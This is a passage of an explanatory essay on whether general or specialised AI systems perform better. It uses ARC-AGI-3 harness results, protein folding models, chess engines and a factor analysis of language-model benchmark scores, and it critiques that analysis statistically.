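The software around a model (its harness) can matter even more in the interactive games of ARC-AGI-3. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on these games with two harnesses and described the results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's own features for managing context (the text a model can consult at one time).

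Extra actions lower the score even when a model eventually wins, so the 37-point difference does not mean that Astra failed to finish 37% of the games with the Standard harness. A model takes extra actions when it loses track of an earlier discovery and has to repeat it, which better context management could plausibly prevent.

The network also accounts for much of the performance. The best models scored below 1% in March, and the foundation treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models. Managing context is useful in any long task, so it is not specialised for games in the way that Land's system was for puzzles, but it is still a separate part that engineers designed. Researchers therefore need to state whether they are comparing general models or general systems, since the two can be very different.

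### Proteins and chess

Protein structure prediction is the best-known success of a specialised system. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules that folds into a particular shape. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted these shapes far more accurately than its rivals in a 2020 competition. It learned from about 170,000 known structures and from the sequences of related proteins. DeepMind also designed the architecture for this task. For example, some layers compare the distances between three parts of the chain at a time, because if A is close to B and B is close to C, A can't be far from C.

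Later work suggests that the data may matter more than the architecture. ESMFold, which Meta published in 2022, used an ordinary language model trained to fill gaps in protein sequences. It was much faster than AlphaFold 2 because it did not need to look up related proteins, but it was less accurate. On proteins from the 2020 competition it scored 0.68, compared with 0.85 for AlphaFold 2, where 1 is a perfect match. In 2025, researchers at Apple introduced SimpleFold, which used standard transformer layers and came close to the leading specialised systems on common tests. It trained on about 9 million structures, most of them predicted by earlier folding programs, so the simpler architecture depended on the output of specialised ones.

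Programs built to predict protein structures cannot write a proof or play a game, but scientists still rely on them, and a general model that needs a structure can run one. This fits the prediction by Goldfeder and colleagues that a single system will struggle to match AlphaFold without specialised parts. But the prediction is hard to refute, because a general system with a folding program attached also counts as having a specialised part.

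For decades, the best chess engines judged positions with formulas that people wrote by hand. AlphaZero, a more general successor to AlphaGo Zero, learned chess by playing against itself. In a 1,000-game match against one version of Stockfish, the leading hand-written engine, AlphaZero won 155 games, lost six and drew the rest. It also learned Go and shogi (Japanese chess) using the same procedure.

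In 2020, Stockfish's developers added a small neural network to evaluate chess positions, and they later removed the hand-written formula that had done this. Much of the network's training data came from Leela Chess Zero, an open project modelled on AlphaZero, so a specialised system became stronger by using the output of a general procedure. Stockfish has won most of the major computer tournaments since then. Its search is still highly specialised for chess and examines millions of positions per second, but it evaluates them with a learned network.

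Language models have been much weaker at chess. In the final of a tournament that the data-science site Kaggle ran in August 2025, Grok 4 repeatedly gave away valuable pieces and lost to o3 by four games to none. Later models may well be better, but to match the chess engine Stockfish without outside help, they would have to make up for its enormous advantage in search. Chess and protein folding suit specialised systems because the tasks stay the same for years, which makes it worth spending a lot of effort on one small domain.

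### Whether abilities rise together

If general systems rely on one underlying ability, a model that is better at mathematics should also tend to be better at programming and science. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, tested this by treating 14 common benchmarks as a set of intelligence tests and 39 language models, released between 2019 and 2025, as the people taking them. Only 246 of the 546 possible scores were available, so the main analysis uses 19 models with complete results on five benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and advanced science.

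Krakauer uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most from one model to another. If this sum accounts for nearly all the variation, a single number per model is enough to reconstruct most of its results. When all pairs of K benchmarks have the same correlation r, the share that the first component explains is

(1 + (K − 1)r) / K.

For five benchmarks, the share ranges from 20% when they are unrelated (r = 0) to 100% when they always rise and fall together (r = 1).

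The first component explained 90% of the variation. Part of this is because newer models tend to be better at everything. To correct for that, Krakauer estimated how fast scores on each benchmark rose over time, then analysed how far each model scored above or below the level expected for its release date. The average correlation was then 0.71, and the first component explained 77%, as the formula predicts. So a model that did well on one benchmark for its time usually did well on the others. Krakauer also cites a larger study of 591 models by Ilić and Gignac (2024), in which a common factor explained about 66% of the variation.

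#### Whether the common factor has weakened

The "fall" in the title refers to a decline in how much of the variation in benchmark scores the first component explains. On the five benchmarks, it explained 92% among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77% among seven from the following six months. Krakauer attributes the difference to developers building more specialised models. In a later group, which includes models trained to reason at length, the share was 64% on four benchmarks.

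The 64% figure is almost worthless as evidence because it comes from only four models. Four models can yield at most three components, so the first would explain at least a third of the variation even if the scores were random. Krakauer acknowledges that this group is too small for the statistical test used on the others. In each group that was large enough, the test found exactly one common factor.

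The fall from 92% to 77% may also have a simpler explanation. Models' scores become more alike as they approach the top of a benchmark, so random error makes up more of the remaining difference. Suppose every score reflects the same single ability plus random error with a standard deviation of 3 points. If ability varies between models with a standard deviation of 10 points, the correlation between benchmarks is 10²/(10² + 3²) = 0.92, and the first component explains 93% of the variance. If the standard deviation of ability is only 5 points, the correlation is 0.74 and the first component's share falls to 79%. This drop is close to the reported one, even though no model in the example has specialised.

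Krakauer also removed the first component and found that seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. Removing a common component produces negative correlations automatically. If five benchmarks were all equally correlated to begin with, every remaining correlation would be −1/(5 − 1) = −0.25. Krakauer interprets the negative correlations as a sign that models gain one ability at the expense of another, but an average this close to −0.25 is what we would expect without any trade-off.

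Competition mathematics and advanced science remained positively correlated (0.59), as did school arithmetic and programming (0.53). There may well be clusters of more closely related abilities, but they account for little of the variation, since the first component had already explained 90% of it.

#### What a common factor could be

In the 2011 debate, Yudkowsky cited *g*, the common factor in human intelligence tests, as one reason to think that powerful general designs remain undiscovered. Hanson replied that *g* could instead reflect a single resource in the brain.

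Computing power is an obvious candidate for such a resource in AI. Suppose several companies each build five separate modules, one for each benchmark, and divide their budgets equally among them. If a module's score depends only on how much the company spends on it, the richest company will come first on all five benchmarks and the poorest last. The scores will be highly correlated, and a single factor will explain nearly all the variation in them, even though the modules share nothing with each other.

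Shared training data could have the same effect. Most of these models learned from overlapping collections of internet text, and Krakauer notes that companies also design models with known benchmarks in mind. A company that collects better text will probably have better examples of mathematics, science and programming. The common factor is good evidence that breadth and capability have been correlated in language models, but either a general learner or a well-funded set of modules could produce it.

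### Why general systems win

Contest results have the same difficulty. A general system can beat a specialist for at least three reasons: it may have had more practice in the domain itself, used more computing while answering, or benefited from something it learned elsewhere, which is the only one of the three that counts as transfer.

Suppose a general model receives 1,000 units of training, 2% of it in mathematics, while a specialist receives 5 units, all in mathematics. The general model has had 20 units of training in mathematics, four times as much as the specialist. It could outperform the specialist even if the other 980 units taught it nothing useful for mathematics. The largest companies mostly build general models, so many real comparisons are likely to have a similar imbalance.

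Broad training data can help in a similar way. Data drawn from most of the internet includes olympiad solutions, programming tutorials and discussions of ARC puzzles, even if nobody chose them to prepare a model for those tasks. A model that seems to handle an unfamiliar domain may therefore be relying on ordinary learning from examples of that domain in its training data.

A specialist's win is just as hard to interpret. Stockfish has a huge advantage over language models in search, so its lead at chess does not show that chess has nothing in common with other domains. AlphaFold's success does not show that general learning is useless for proteins either, because no one has published a comparison with a general model given the same data and the same amount of training.

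The controlled studies of transfer avoid these problems by changing only what a network learns first, but they use small models and modest tests. A similar experiment with programming contests would train two copies of one model on the same set of programming problems. The first copy would then train further on those problems, while the second would train for the same time on law, biology and mathematics. If the second copy did better at the next International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) with the same number of submissions and the same amount of computing, the improvement would be due to its training in the other domains.
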